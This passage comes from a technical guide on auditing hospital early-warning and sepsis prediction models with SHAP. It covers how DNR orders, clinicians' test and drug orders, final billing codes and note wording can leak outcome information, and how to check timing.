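The main objection to excluding DNR patients is that many of them can recover and want treatment, and an early warning is supposed to arrive before the order applies. The evidence mostly supports this objection. In the study by Keegan and colleagues, 211 patients (8.1%) already had an order when they entered intensive care, so the order hadn't kept them out. *Characterizing patients issued DNR orders who are ultimately discharged alive*, a Japanese study, found that patients without cancer who went home alive were more likely to have received their order early in the stay. If the Medicare figures are a guide, excluding everyone with an order on admission would remove about one older patient in six.

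A serious argument against alerting staff to patients with DNR orders is that it may lead to unwanted intervention. In the study by Ye and colleagues, 76 of the 99 high-risk patients had a DNR order, so a team that answered every alert would have spent most of its time with patients who had refused resuscitation. Some of them would have wanted to be left alone, although others would have wanted antibiotics or a transfer. Unwanted intervention is a risk even when staff expect a patient to die. In the Ottawa study, 7 of the 295 such patients had an emergency team called in their last 24 hours.

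Those seven patients are a reason to suppress rescue alerts for patients receiving comfort care, but not for every patient with a DNR order. The New Jersey and Kaiser rules both make this distinction. Similarly, when Warmels and colleagues selected charts, they didn't classify a death as expected because of a DNR order alone. A sensible default is to score DNR patients on their physical condition, display their code status in the alert, and let the clinician decide what to offer. If a patient has an order against intensive care, an alert is useless when the only response is a transfer there, but it can still help when the team can treat the patient on the ward.

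### What the audit will find in each case

An auditor can look for these patterns in a beeswarm plot, which has a row for each input and, in each row, a dot for each patient. The dot's position shows the SHAP value, and its colour shows the input's value. If a DNR order raises the score, patients with an order form a separate cluster far to the right, while everyone else is in a tight group just left of zero. If the order lowers the score, the cluster is far to the left and the tight group is just right of zero.

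| How the model treats the order | What the SHAP plots show | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a model of death | Large positive values in patients with an order, sometimes alongside normal vital signs | Whether the order came before the alert, and whether it pushed the score over the threshold |
| Input to a model of intensive care transfer, or of events in full-code patients only | Negative values in patients with an order | Missed events among DNR patients, since the order will rarely appear as a driver of alerts |
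| Input to a model with a combined outcome | Values near zero, or on both sides of it | Separate models for death and for transfer |
| DNR patients excluded from training | No row for the order, or values of exactly zero | When the excluded patients received their orders, and whether the live system scores such patients anyway |
| Input dropped | No row for the order, but comfort drugs or palliative consultations may move up the ranking | Conditional SHAP values with the order added back to the list |
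| Input to a goals-of-care alert | Large positive values, as in a model of death | Whether the conversation had already taken place |

The beeswarm plot doesn't show when anything happened, so the auditor should also attribute the rise in each score to its inputs. A switch to comfort care is recognizable in that attribution because orders for an opioid, a sedative, an antipsychotic and an anticholinergic all contribute within about an hour, while pulse, blood pressure and oxygen contribute almost nothing. The drugs may not rank near the top individually, so the auditor should group them with the other end-of-life inputs.

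Missing tests can raise or lower a risk score. A model trained mostly on patients who were getting better may have learned that few blood tests mean low risk, as the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues did with blood urea nitrogen. A dying patient's score could then fall after the switch to comfort care, which would look like recovery on a plot.

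## Medications and test orders that reflect clinicians' suspicion

Morphine and other comfort drugs appear in the record once staff have decided how to care for a dying patient. Doctors order antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate tests when they suspect an infection. Because they are often right, a model that uses these orders can predict sepsis well without giving staff any new information.

### How an order becomes an alert

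Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured when doctors place these orders. They studied 77,582 adult stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 84.8% of the septic stays, a doctor ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The median order came 55 minutes before that point for antibiotics, 46 minutes for cultures and 43 minutes for lactate tests.

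The hospital ran the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which recalculated its score every 20 minutes and included antibiotics among its inputs. The table shows how an alert could arise for a patient whose orders follow those medians.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | A doctor examines the patient and suspects an infection |
| 11:05 | The doctor orders antibiotics |
| 11:14 | The doctor orders blood cultures |
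| 11:17 | The doctor orders a lactate test |
| 11:20 | The model recalculates with the new orders, the score passes the threshold and the alert fires |
| 12:00 | The patient meets the criteria for sepsis |

This alert counts as a success with 40 minutes' warning if it is judged only on whether it came before sepsis. But the doctor receives it 15 minutes after ordering antibiotics and learns nothing from it. If the patient has no infection, the alert could also do harm, because the doctor may take it as independent confirmation of a mistaken suspicion.

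Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage, but the orders are already in the record when the alert fires, so they are proxies for the doctor's suspicion.

### When the order matters more than the result

*Biases in electronic health record date*, a summary from the Royal New Zealand College of General Practitioners (RNZCGP), gives the main results of a 2018 BMJ study by Agniel and colleagues on the predictive value of test orders. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests (86%), the presence of an order was significantly associated with survival three years later, whatever the result. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing of the orders (the hour, the day of the week and how often staff repeated the test) predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

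On average, patients with an abnormal white blood cell count survive longer than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual hour. Staff do many blood draws on a routine schedule, so a clinician who orders a count in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) distinguish a non-routine order, which records a clinician's decision, from its result, which records the patient's condition. In their example, a doctor who fears a heart attack orders troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle, and the result is normal. The doctor rules out a heart attack, but the model may still rate the patient as high risk because of the order. The doctor may then order more tests to look for whatever the model seems to have detected.

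A model can learn from lactate orders even without an input called "lactate ordered". It can use whether a result is missing, how many results there are or how long ago the last one arrived. A SHAP plot may show all of this in a row labelled "lactate", which a reviewer will naturally assume reflects the patient's blood lactate level.

A second background can separate the contribution of having a test from the contribution of its result. Suppose a model adds 0 to the log-odds of sepsis if a patient has no lactate result, 0.8 if the result is normal and 2.0 if it is raised, and lactate does not interact with any other input. If 70% of the background patients have no result, 20% have a normal one and 10% have a raised one, lactate adds 0.36 on average. Among only the background patients who had the test, it adds 1.2 on average. The table gives lactate's interventional SHAP value for each patient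 against the full background and then against the tested patients only.

| Patient's lactate | Background: all patients | Background: tested patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No result | −0.36 | n/a | n/a |
| Normal | 0.44 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| Raised | 1.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

With the usual background, a normal lactate raises the predicted risk of sepsis, which would puzzle any clinician. The difference of 0.84 comes from having the test at all. It accounts for about half of the SHAP value of a raised lactate, even though a raised lactate is a sound reason for an alert. The split is this clean only because the model has no interactions, but the comparison is easy and worth making for any test that doctors order selectively.

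#### Predicting death from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a model on hospital charges to test how well it could predict from clinicians' actions alone. Their data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The model's inputs were each patient's demographic details, the circumstances of admission and every item billed on the first calendar day, such as a chest X-ray or a dose of aspirin. The inputs did not include vital signs, test results or notes.

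| Outcome | AUROC, charges model | AUROC, published model with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model with full records may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders, and that it should beat the charges model before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients. That is good advice, but the claim about looking over shoulders doesn't follow from the AUROCs alone, because orders and measurements carry much of the same information. A model that used only vital signs might also do nearly as well as one with full records, and that wouldn't mean it was copying doctors. The two columns also come from different hospitals, and the charges model could use age and type of admission, which predict a good deal on their own. SHAP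 is useful here because it shows which of two overlapping sources a particular model relies on.

They want to keep such models. A hospital could use one to plan staffing. It could also compare the model's predictions with those of a model that analyzes scans, and investigate the patients on whom the two disagree.

### Blood-pressure drugs and heparin

Two studies used SHAP and found a medication pushing predictions upward, and their authors reached opposite verdicts.

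Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, trained a neural network to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension (high blood pressure) in the next three years. They meant to exclude anyone already taking blood-pressure drugs without a recorded diagnosis. But some of those drugs had high SHAP values when summed over a sample of 5,000 patients. The filter had missed patients because of alternative spellings, coding errors and drugs that weren't linked to the right category. These patients probably had hypertension already, so for them the model was predicting when somebody would enter the diagnosis.

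After consulting clinicians, the researchers removed the affected patients, kept the drugs as inputs and retrained the model. The AUROC on the validation data fell from 0.924 to 0.922. That change was too small to alert anyone to the fault, and an auditor who checked only how the drugs affected AUROC might have dismissed them as harmless. The filter had presumably missed few patients, but the model's predictions for them were worthless.

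Another hypertension model had the same problem on a larger scale. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, noticed that five of the model's six most important inputs were common blood-pressure drugs, including lisinopril and amlodipine. The original article had discussed age, chronic disease and mental illness as predictors, and left the full ranking to an appendix. The 2021 paper also describes a model of intensive care admission for COVID-19 patients that had an AUROC of 0.76 with mechanical ventilation as an input and 0.64 without it. Ventilation usually starts after admission to intensive care, so it revealed the outcome.

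Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues say that no statistical method can identify this kind of fault, and they recommend working out how each input leads to the outcome over time. Grout and colleagues' experience mostly supports them. SHAP picked out the drugs, but recognizing the problem required people who knew what the drugs were for.

Heparin, by contrast, is a subtle but useful sign of illness, according to Chung, Fong and colleagues (2023). In *Prediction of American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, they trained language models on anaesthesiologists' preoperative notes to predict physical status class, which runs from I for a healthy patient to V for one who will probably die without the operation. SHAP values for one model showed that "subcutaneous heparin" in the medication list pushed predictions towards the sicker classes. The
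injections indicate illness because hospitals give them to bed-bound inpatients to prevent blood clots, and inpatients are generally sicker than people who come in for same-day surgery. Chung and colleagues say much the same of ertapenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic.

Their verdict is reasonable for the uses they have in mind, such as sorting patients before surgery and checking bills, but their example is less reassuring. A young patient needed an operation for a perforated appendix. The anaesthesiologist had assigned class I, while the model predicted class IV or V, with heparin and ertapenem both contributing. This was one of 40 extreme disagreements. Three other anaesthesiologists rated those 40 cases from the notes, and their ratings were on average about one class away from the model's predictions, compared with three classes for the original ratings. So the model may have been closer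 to the truth in many of these cases. But a previously healthy person who spends a night in hospital with appendicitis can also receive heparin as a matter of hospital routine.

A blood-pressure drug is a faulty input to a model that predicts new hypertension because the condition has usually begun before the prescription. Heparin, however, usually comes before the decision that Chung and colleagues want to predict, and it carries real information about where the patient has been. It would still be a poor reason to page a rescue team. On a ward where nearly every patient receives heparin, its SHAP value for those patients would be close to zero, and patients without it could get a negative value just because they can walk.

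### A missing test can hide a missed diagnosis

In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) consider the opposite case, in which nobody suspects a problem. The doctor doesn't order a lactate test, the model treats the missing result as a sign of low risk, and the low score reassures the doctor, who waits even longer to order the test. They call this an awareness deadlock, and in that situation using a model would be worse than not having one.

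Data from Massachusetts General Hospital show how much a model could learn from a missing lactate test. Among the patients used for training, 51% of those without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. In a later group, the figures were 44% and 2%. By these figures, the absence of a test divides the odds of sepsis by between 20 and 50, which is more than most vital signs could do. The pattern depends on doctors recognising sepsis, which they usually do, so it fails for the patients they overlook.

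One published model, with an AUROC of at least 0.93, replaced every missing value with −9,999. Prasad and colleagues object that this gives patients without a lactate test an impossibly low, and therefore reassuring, lactate value. In a model built from decision trees, the number may serve only as a label for "missing", but the effect is similar because the model will learn from the training data that untested patients seldom have sepsis. An auditor who finds −9,999 on a SHAP plot should interpret it as a test that nobody ordered.

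To avoid the deadlock, they built models for use at triage, when a patient has just arrived and nobody has ordered anything. They trained on 1,164 emergency patients and tested on another 499, then on 784 patients from four hospitals. The simplest model used only age, gender and the first vital signs, which staff record for nearly everyone. The second left out low temperature and added a yes-or-no entry for major long-term illness and the answers to three questions:

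- Did anyone report fatigue or confusion?
- Had someone documented a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived?
- Did the patient have a typical combination of infection symptoms, such as flank pain with fever?

In the 499 test patients, the first model had an AUROC of 0.77 and the second had 0.83. Across the four hospitals, the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 and the second's from 0.78 to 0.83. At a screening threshold, the second model caught 79% of sepsis cases, and 52% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The 52% would be much lower in an ordinary emergency department, because the researchers had added extra septic patients to their sample.

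Comparing these lower AUROCs with 0.93 would mislead a hospital, because the triage models had to work without the clues in doctors' orders. One of the three questions, whether an earlier clinician was worried, is still a proxy for suspicion. It seems defensible, because it passes a referring doctor's concern to a team that may not have noticed it. However, blinded reviewers answered the questions from the charts, and busy triage staff may answer less carefully. The study also doesn't show how often a deadlock happens in practice. Prasad and colleagues describe it as a theoretical risk.

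In an audit, this fault will appear among the missed events. The sign is a large negative SHAP value for lactate in a patient who developed sepsis but had no lactate result.

### Scoring the model before anyone has acted

Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's model using its highest score in each stay up to a cut-off. They then moved the cut-off progressively earlier, so that fewer scores counted.

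| Scores that count | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a culture or lactate | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model was no better than chance, since its positive predictive value of 5% matches the share of all stays that involved sepsis. Performance also varied by type of order, with an AUROC of 0.53 for scores from before the first blood culture and 0.61 for scores from before the first fluids.

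Reliance on orders seems to explain some of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 in Epic's model, but perhaps not most of it. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits. It did not use orders, yet it fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, a loss of 0.09 against 0.15 for Epic's model. Earlier predictions are harder for any model because less has happened to the patient. The evaluation method may also contribute, because half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and so probably had longer to produce one high score. For a hospital deciding whether to keep the alerts, the last row matters more than the reason for the drop.

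The second version of Epic's model did far better in the study by Wong and colleagues, where its AUROC stayed at 0.80 or above even before clinicians suspected sepsis. The model, the local tuning and the hospitals all differed from Michigan's, so it's hard to say what explains the higher performance. Still, the result shows that a sepsis model can perform well before doctors act.

#### Leaving out patients whom doctors already suspect

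Developers can also build the restriction into the model from the start. Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting*, excluded any patient at a St. Louis hospital who had received antibiotics or had a culture taken in the 48 hours before the prediction, along with patients recently in surgery or intensive care. These and other rules removed 331,201 of 401,235 stays. In the remaining stays, the model predicted sepsis six hours ahead with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.699 for a version of the National Early Warning Score.

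They then replayed the test patients' stays hour by hour, as a live system would see them, and reapplied the exclusions each hour. The model raised an alert in 3,532 stays, of which 388 (11.0%) involved sepsis, and it caught 69.7% of the septic patients. In the 48 hours after the first alert, staff took cultures from 23.9% of the patients and gave 13.2% antibiotics or similar drugs. The staff never saw the alerts, so some of these alerts could have given doctors a useful head start.

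Even so, SHAP ranked two odd inputs among the most important. One was the Coombs test, which looks for antibodies on red blood cells and probably has nothing to do with sepsis. Its result was missing for 60.1% of septic patients and 70.3% of the others, so the model seems to have learned from who had the test. The other was "anticonvulsants", which 46.6% of septic patients and 36.6% of the others had received. The drug database includes magnesium and lorazepam in this category, though doctors often give them for reasons other than seizures. Excluding patients with a suspected infection therefore still leaves signs of doctors' other concerns in the data.

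Excluding orders from a model's inputs also does not change the outcome it is trained to predict. Yu and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, under which a patient needs both cultures and antibiotics to count as having a suspected infection, and dated the onset of sepsis to whichever came first. Their model was therefore learning to predict when doctors would act, even though it never had those orders as inputs. Doctors may also act later than they should. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed written cases based on eight real patients and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. If that gap is typical, a warning six hours before onset would come about an hour after clinicians would recommend starting antibiotics.

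The choice of comparison patients can make early prediction look easier than it is. *Machine Learning-based Clinical Decision Support for Infection Risk Prediction* (Feng, Noren and colleagues, 2023) reports an AUROC of 0.88 one hour before clinicians first suspected a hospital-acquired infection, and above 0.85 for the 48 hours before that. For most hospitals, the comparison group was patients who had no infection diagnosis and never had a culture. This excludes patients who looked infected and had a culture but turned out not to have an infection, and they are the most likely to cause false alerts on a ward.

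#### Recent models

Several teams have recently removed treatments from their models' inputs, but that alone doesn't show that a model works before clinicians suspect an illness. In *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction*, Oliveira, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) excluded antibiotics, fluids, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) so that their models could not learn from treatment. Their best model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of about 0.87. However, all 35,215 intensive care stays already involved sepsis, so the study concerns what happens after the diagnosis. The inputs also included clinical scores, and one of these, the SOFA score for organ failure, includes points for vasopressors, so information about an excluded treatment can still reach a model.

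Northwestern University's *AI models predict sepsis in children, enable preemptive care* (2025) describes models that identify children in the emergency department who will later develop sepsis. A child can already be on antibiotics before meeting the criteria for sepsis, so an auditor would want separate results for children who had not yet been treated.

In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (2026), doctors reviewed the charts of 3,995 ward patients with a high score on eCART, an early warning system based on demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. They found that 2,480 of the patients were deteriorating and recorded which treatments would have been lifesaving. A sizable fraction of these patients had not received the treatment when the score rose. Counting them directly measures how many alerts could have changed a patient's treatment.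 The researchers also trained models to recommend treatments and kept treatments out of the inputs, although some versions could still learn from which measurements were missing.

### The case for keeping orders in the model

Duke University Hospital, by contrast, deliberately included whether a patient has received antibiotics and whether staff have measured lactate as inputs to its sepsis model. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, Sepsis Watch, which Duke launched in its emergency department in November 2018. The team's earlier work had shown that such inputs improved performance, and the clinical leaders cared more about positive predictive value than about being able to interpret the model.

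Duke also had a different problem, in that its patients often received the first items of the recommended sepsis treatment but missed those due three and six hours later. The alerts go to a rapid response nurse, who calls the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. If the doctor confirms sepsis, the nurse moves the patient to a treatment list and tracks the remaining items. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital doesn't know that a doctor has just ordered antibiotics, so an alert based on that order can still give the nurse new information.

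This is a good answer to the complaint that such alerts are always useless, and it fits Lasko and colleagues' argument that a model should have the information a radiologist would ask for. But it is a weaker justification than it seems, because a separate set of rules already checks every five minutes whether a patient meets the sepsis criteria, and those rules could start the tracking without a prediction model. The model is meant to find patients before they meet the criteria. Better overall performance isn't enough to show that it does, because the gain may come entirely from patients whom a doctor has already begun to treat. Duke's choice is sound if the hospital reports performance separately for patients already being treated and those who aren't.

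### A timeline test for any drug or order

To check a suspect drug or test, an auditor can build a timeline for each sampled alert, noting when the clinician placed the order, when the model received it, when the alert first fired and when the predicted event occurred. The model can receive a drug order hours after the clinician placed it, because some systems send a drug to the model only after a nurse has given it. The auditor also needs the time of the first sign that anyone suspected the condition, which may be an order that the model doesn't use. The chart should show why the clinician placed each order.

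| Sequence | Likely meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, order, event | The order did not drive the alert, which may have told staff something new | Cultures taken after an alert in the St. Louis replay |
| Order, alert, event | The alert repeats a suspicion, and helps only if the recipient did not already know of it | Antibiotics in Epic's first sepsis model; Duke's nurses are the exception |
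| Event, order, alert | The outcome had already happened, so the patient should not be in the data | Blood-pressure drugs in a model of new hypertension |
| Routine order, then alert | The order reflects hospital practice, and the alert needs another reason behind it | Heparin for a patient in bed |
| No order, no alert, event | The missing test may have kept the score down | No lactate test in a patient with unsuspected sepsis |

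An order that came before the alert did not necessarily cause it, so the auditor should also use SHAP to find which features raised the score. If breathing rate and blood pressure explain most of the rise, the alert is sound, though it may still be unhelpful because the doctor had already suspected the problem.

Using only the first alert in each stay excludes most orders that an earlier alert prompted, and data from a silent deployment contain no such orders.

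The auditor then counts how many true alerts came before the first sign of suspicion, and by how long. If 40 of 60 true alerts came after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, the hospital can expect at most a third of its true alerts to give doctors new information. The auditor should decide in advance which orders count as suspicion and report results for both a broad and a narrow list, since the Michigan figures changed considerably depending on the list used.

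The last step is to recalculate the AUROC and positive predictive value using only scores from before clinicians suspected the event. Patients who never had the event also need a cut-off. If they had an order that reflects suspicion, the cut-off can be the time of that order. Otherwise, the auditor can use the cut-off of a patient who did have the event, at the same number of hours after admission, so that both groups have the same amount of time to trigger an alert.

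## Diagnosis codes and clinical notes that reveal the outcome

A drug order is timestamped when someone places it, so an auditor can check whether it came before or after the alert. Diagnosis codes often have no usable timestamp, and a clinical note can have several that conflict. Both can include information about how the stay ended, which a model can then use.

### Billing codes arrive after the patient has left

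US hospitals bill insurers with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), including Z66 for a DNR order. Staff can add and change codes during a stay, but coders finalise the list only after discharge. Research databases often keep only the final list.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine a patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain. It turns out to be appendicitis, septic shock follows, and the patient dies after a cardiac arrest several days later. On the first day, a live model could have used only the code for abdominal pain. A model trained on the final list of diagnosis codes also gets septic shock and cardiac arrest, as though they were known from the start.

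To measure how much this hindsight improves prediction, they used 422,534 admissions between 2008 and 2019 from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Of these, 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. They trained three kinds of model on diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs, test results or drugs, and tested them on the most recent fifth of admissions. The AUROCs were 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost and 0.971 for a random forest. Published models that used much more of the same hospital's records did worse.

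The codes with the highest odds ratios in the logistic regression explain why.

| Code | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |

A diagnosis of brain death is itself the outcome. Based on its odds ratio, the palliative care code would raise an otherwise identical patient's risk from 2% to 67%. The code for DNR status ranked first in XGBoost and second in the random forest. Ramadan and colleagues also show codes for physical restraints and for a procedure the patient declined among the top 20, so care decisions leak through billing codes as well as orders.

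Superficial injury of the cornea was an unexpected predictor, ranking 17th in XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians who document something so minor probably have a stable patient, so the code would lower the predicted risk. But scratched corneas are also a known complication of deep sedation, so the code may instead raise it. The study ranked codes in its tree models by measures that have no sign, so the ranking is consistent with both explanations, whereas SHAP values would have shown whether the code raised or lowered the predicted risk.

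Among 92 well-cited studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor to predict an outcome during a hospital admission, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that same admission as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The count doesn't show how much the codes inflated each model's results. A model that uses codes for diabetes and hypertension, which doctors usually know about on arrival, has a much smaller problem than one that uses the code for septic shock.

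The Alzheimer's study by Alkam and colleagues probably has the larger problem, because even the restricted model they recommend for early use relies on codes for sepsis and kidney injury, which may not exist early in the stay.

#### Which codes a live model can use

Present-on-admission flags help researchers who compare hospitals after the fact, but no live model could read them on the first day, because coders assign each flag after they have assigned the diagnosis code. Even if an illness was present at admission, its entry may have reached the record too late for an alert to use.

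Codes from earlier admissions are safer, as long as nobody has since edited them in a dispute with an insurer. Timestamped entries on a problem list (the clinicians' running list of a patient's conditions) are also safer. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) follow these rules in a model that simulates how intensive care patients progress. Diagnoses from the current stay enter the record only at discharge, and problem-list entries from before admission count as history.

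In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) left diagnosis codes out of a model of deaths after 48 hours in intensive care because MIMIC-IV does not timestamp them. They also found that an earlier version of their model had used the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves.

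Even codes from the emergency visit alone can depend on information that was not in the record at admission. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model in *EarlyDx* to compare 242,729 diagnoses billed for emergency visits with the record at admission. The model classified 32.7% as directly supported, 37.0% as indirectly supported and 30.4% as unsupported. The unsupported diagnoses depended on information such as later cultures or another hospital's scans.

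### When hindsight counts as leakage

The usual advice to developers is the "no time machine" rule, which forbids using information from after the moment of prediction. Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* that clinical models need a more nuanced approach. They consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions, and distinguish appropriate from inappropriate leakage.

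For a ward alert, cadence can be read as how often the model produces a score, since each score needs its own data cut-off. Perspective is whether the model predicts from some point during the stay or analyzes a finished one. Applicability concerns the patients and moments for which the prediction is still useful. A final billing code is acceptable in a model that analyzes last year's deaths to compare hospitals, but not in one that pages a nurse. It would be clearer not to call the first case leakage, since the code exists by the time the model runs. The framework is still helpful because the developer has to describe the use before judging the input.

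A team at Duke that included two of the framework's authors ran into a problem with cadence. *A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's model of sepsis in children, which had an AUROC of 0.936 on past data. In silent deployment, the model ran every 15 minutes and produced about 30 alarms a day, when the team had expected two. Nearly every emergency patient set off an alarm within an hour of arriving.

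The developers cut short only the records of septic children, a mistake that Lasko and colleagues warn about. Those records averaged 39.6 hours, against 77.3 for the others. The software then padded every record with zeros to 168 hours, and a normalisation step let the model detect the amount of padding. The model therefore learned to treat a short record as a sign of sepsis, but on a live ward every record starts out short. When retrained without the normalisation step, the model had an AUROC of 0.782. Record length was not itself an input, so a list of inputs ranked by SHAP value might not have revealed the problem.

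### Notes that state the plan

Notes have dates, so a developer can at least drop the late ones. But staff also write down what they expect to happen, so even a note from well before the event can reveal the outcome.

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used SHAP to look for wording that reveals the outcome and then remove it. Their method, AuditBERT-Discharge, predicts whether a patient will go home the day after elective spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 operations at one academic medical centre, 438 of which were followed by a next-day discharge. Notes can reveal a death or a transfer in the same way.

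The researchers first filtered the notes by date. For patients who left the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of the operation. For everyone else, they dropped notes written on or after the day before discharge. They then trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model pretrained on clinical text, and computed token-level SHAP values on the training notes. Words such as "discharge" and "dc" still ranked highest, along with time phrases suggesting that the patient would leave soon. Date filters can't remove all such cues, because a surgeon may write "anticipate discharge tomorrow" within hours of the operation.

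Next, they masked tokens that had among the largest average SHAP values and also matched a prepared list of discharge-related terms. They masked these tokens only in the training notes, retrained the same model with the same settings, and tested it on unaltered notes.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
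| Recall (share of next-day discharges found) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. If the test set had 88 next-day discharges, as it did in a companion study, the first model found about 60 of them with 38 false positives, and the second found about 50 with 26 false positives.

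#### What the masking experiment supports

The study by Cho and colleagues supports the claim that filtering notes by date doesn't stop a model from relying on discharge language. The evidence that masking fixed this is weaker. They report that SHAP values shifted towards broader descriptions of the patient's condition, but this finding is qualitative, and they didn't compare it with the effect of masking random words. Removing the same number of equally common words might also have made the model's predictions less extreme, which alone can improve the Brier score of an overconfident model. The differences are also small for a test set of this size, and Cho and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

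Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the masked words were legitimate. If a surgeon has already written that a patient should go home tomorrow, a live model could read that sentence, so it isn't leakage, and someone planning tomorrow's beds would want it left in. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, make the same distinction between entries that arrive too late and a clinician's judgment that is already in the record. Most of what AuditBERT-Discharge masked seems to be such judgment.

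The prepared list is another weakness. A token with a high SHAP value stayed in the notes if it wasn't on the list, so "ride arranged" or "cleared by physiotherapy" could have remained. Even the paper's own example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", loses only the word "tomorrow" and still shows that the patient is probably going home.

The time filter has a more basic fault, because it depends on the discharge date. A patient who leaves on the fifth day after surgery can contribute notes up to the third day, while one who leaves the next day contributes notes only from the day of surgery. A mention of the second day after surgery therefore shows that the patient didn't go home on the first. This resembles the Duke leak, and masking "discharge" doesn't remove it, though the model's 512-token limit may have cut off some of the later text. A live system also couldn't apply the filter,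 since it would have to know when the patient will leave. Using only notes saved by a fixed hour on the day of surgery, for every patient, would have avoided the problem.

The hospital may also not need the notes for this prediction. A LightGBM model (another kind of tree model) that used only structured data, such as procedure codes and demographic details, had an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042. The structured data included diagnosis codes, so it needs its own timing check.

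The companion study, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), combined notes with structured data. Before masking, a LightGBM model found 51 of 70 next-day discharges in the validation set. After masking, it flagged nobody at the same threshold of 0.5, although its AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. An auditor who masks words should therefore expect to reset the alert threshold.

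The Brier score in that study fell from 0.09 to 0.02 after masking, but the two sets of results can't describe the same mix of patients. Before masking, 22% of patients went home the next day. The masked model flagged nobody, so it was right only about the patients who stayed, and its reported accuracy of 96% implies that only 4% went home. The Brier score tends to be lower when an event is rare, so the fall is weak evidence that masking improved calibration.

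#### The language that surrounds a death

In a model that predicts death, the equivalent phrases are about comfort care, limits on treatment, family meetings and bereavement support. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on measuring sentiment in intensive care notes, calls such phrases the main route for leakage because they follow from a decision that staff have already made. It recommends checking that each note was written before the prediction, and repeating the analysis once without the last 24 hours of each admission and once without the last 48.

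Repeating the analysis without the last 48 hours before each death is worth doing, but a drop in performance is hard to interpret because those hours are also when a patient's condition is most likely to change in ways an alert should detect. This check only works on past data, since nobody on a ward knows in advance which 48 hours will be a patient's last.

### From a SHAP plot to a timestamp

On a beeswarm plot, a leaked code appears as a few dots far to one side, with the rest close to zero. A ranking by average size can place it low on the list. Suppose 1% of patients have a code with the odds ratio of 220 that Ramadan and colleagues found for cardiac arrest. In a logistic regression, its SHAP value is about 5.3 for each of those patients, but its average size over all patients is only 0.11, half the figure for sepsis in the Alzheimer's study. Sorting the inputs by their largest SHAP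 values as well as by their averages makes such codes easier to find.

During silent deployment, the auditor can also look for leaked codes by computing SHAP values for past stays and current patients against the same background. A code that is added after discharge will dominate some of the past scores. For current patients, its SHAP value will be small, opposite in sign and similar for everyone, because nobody has the code yet.

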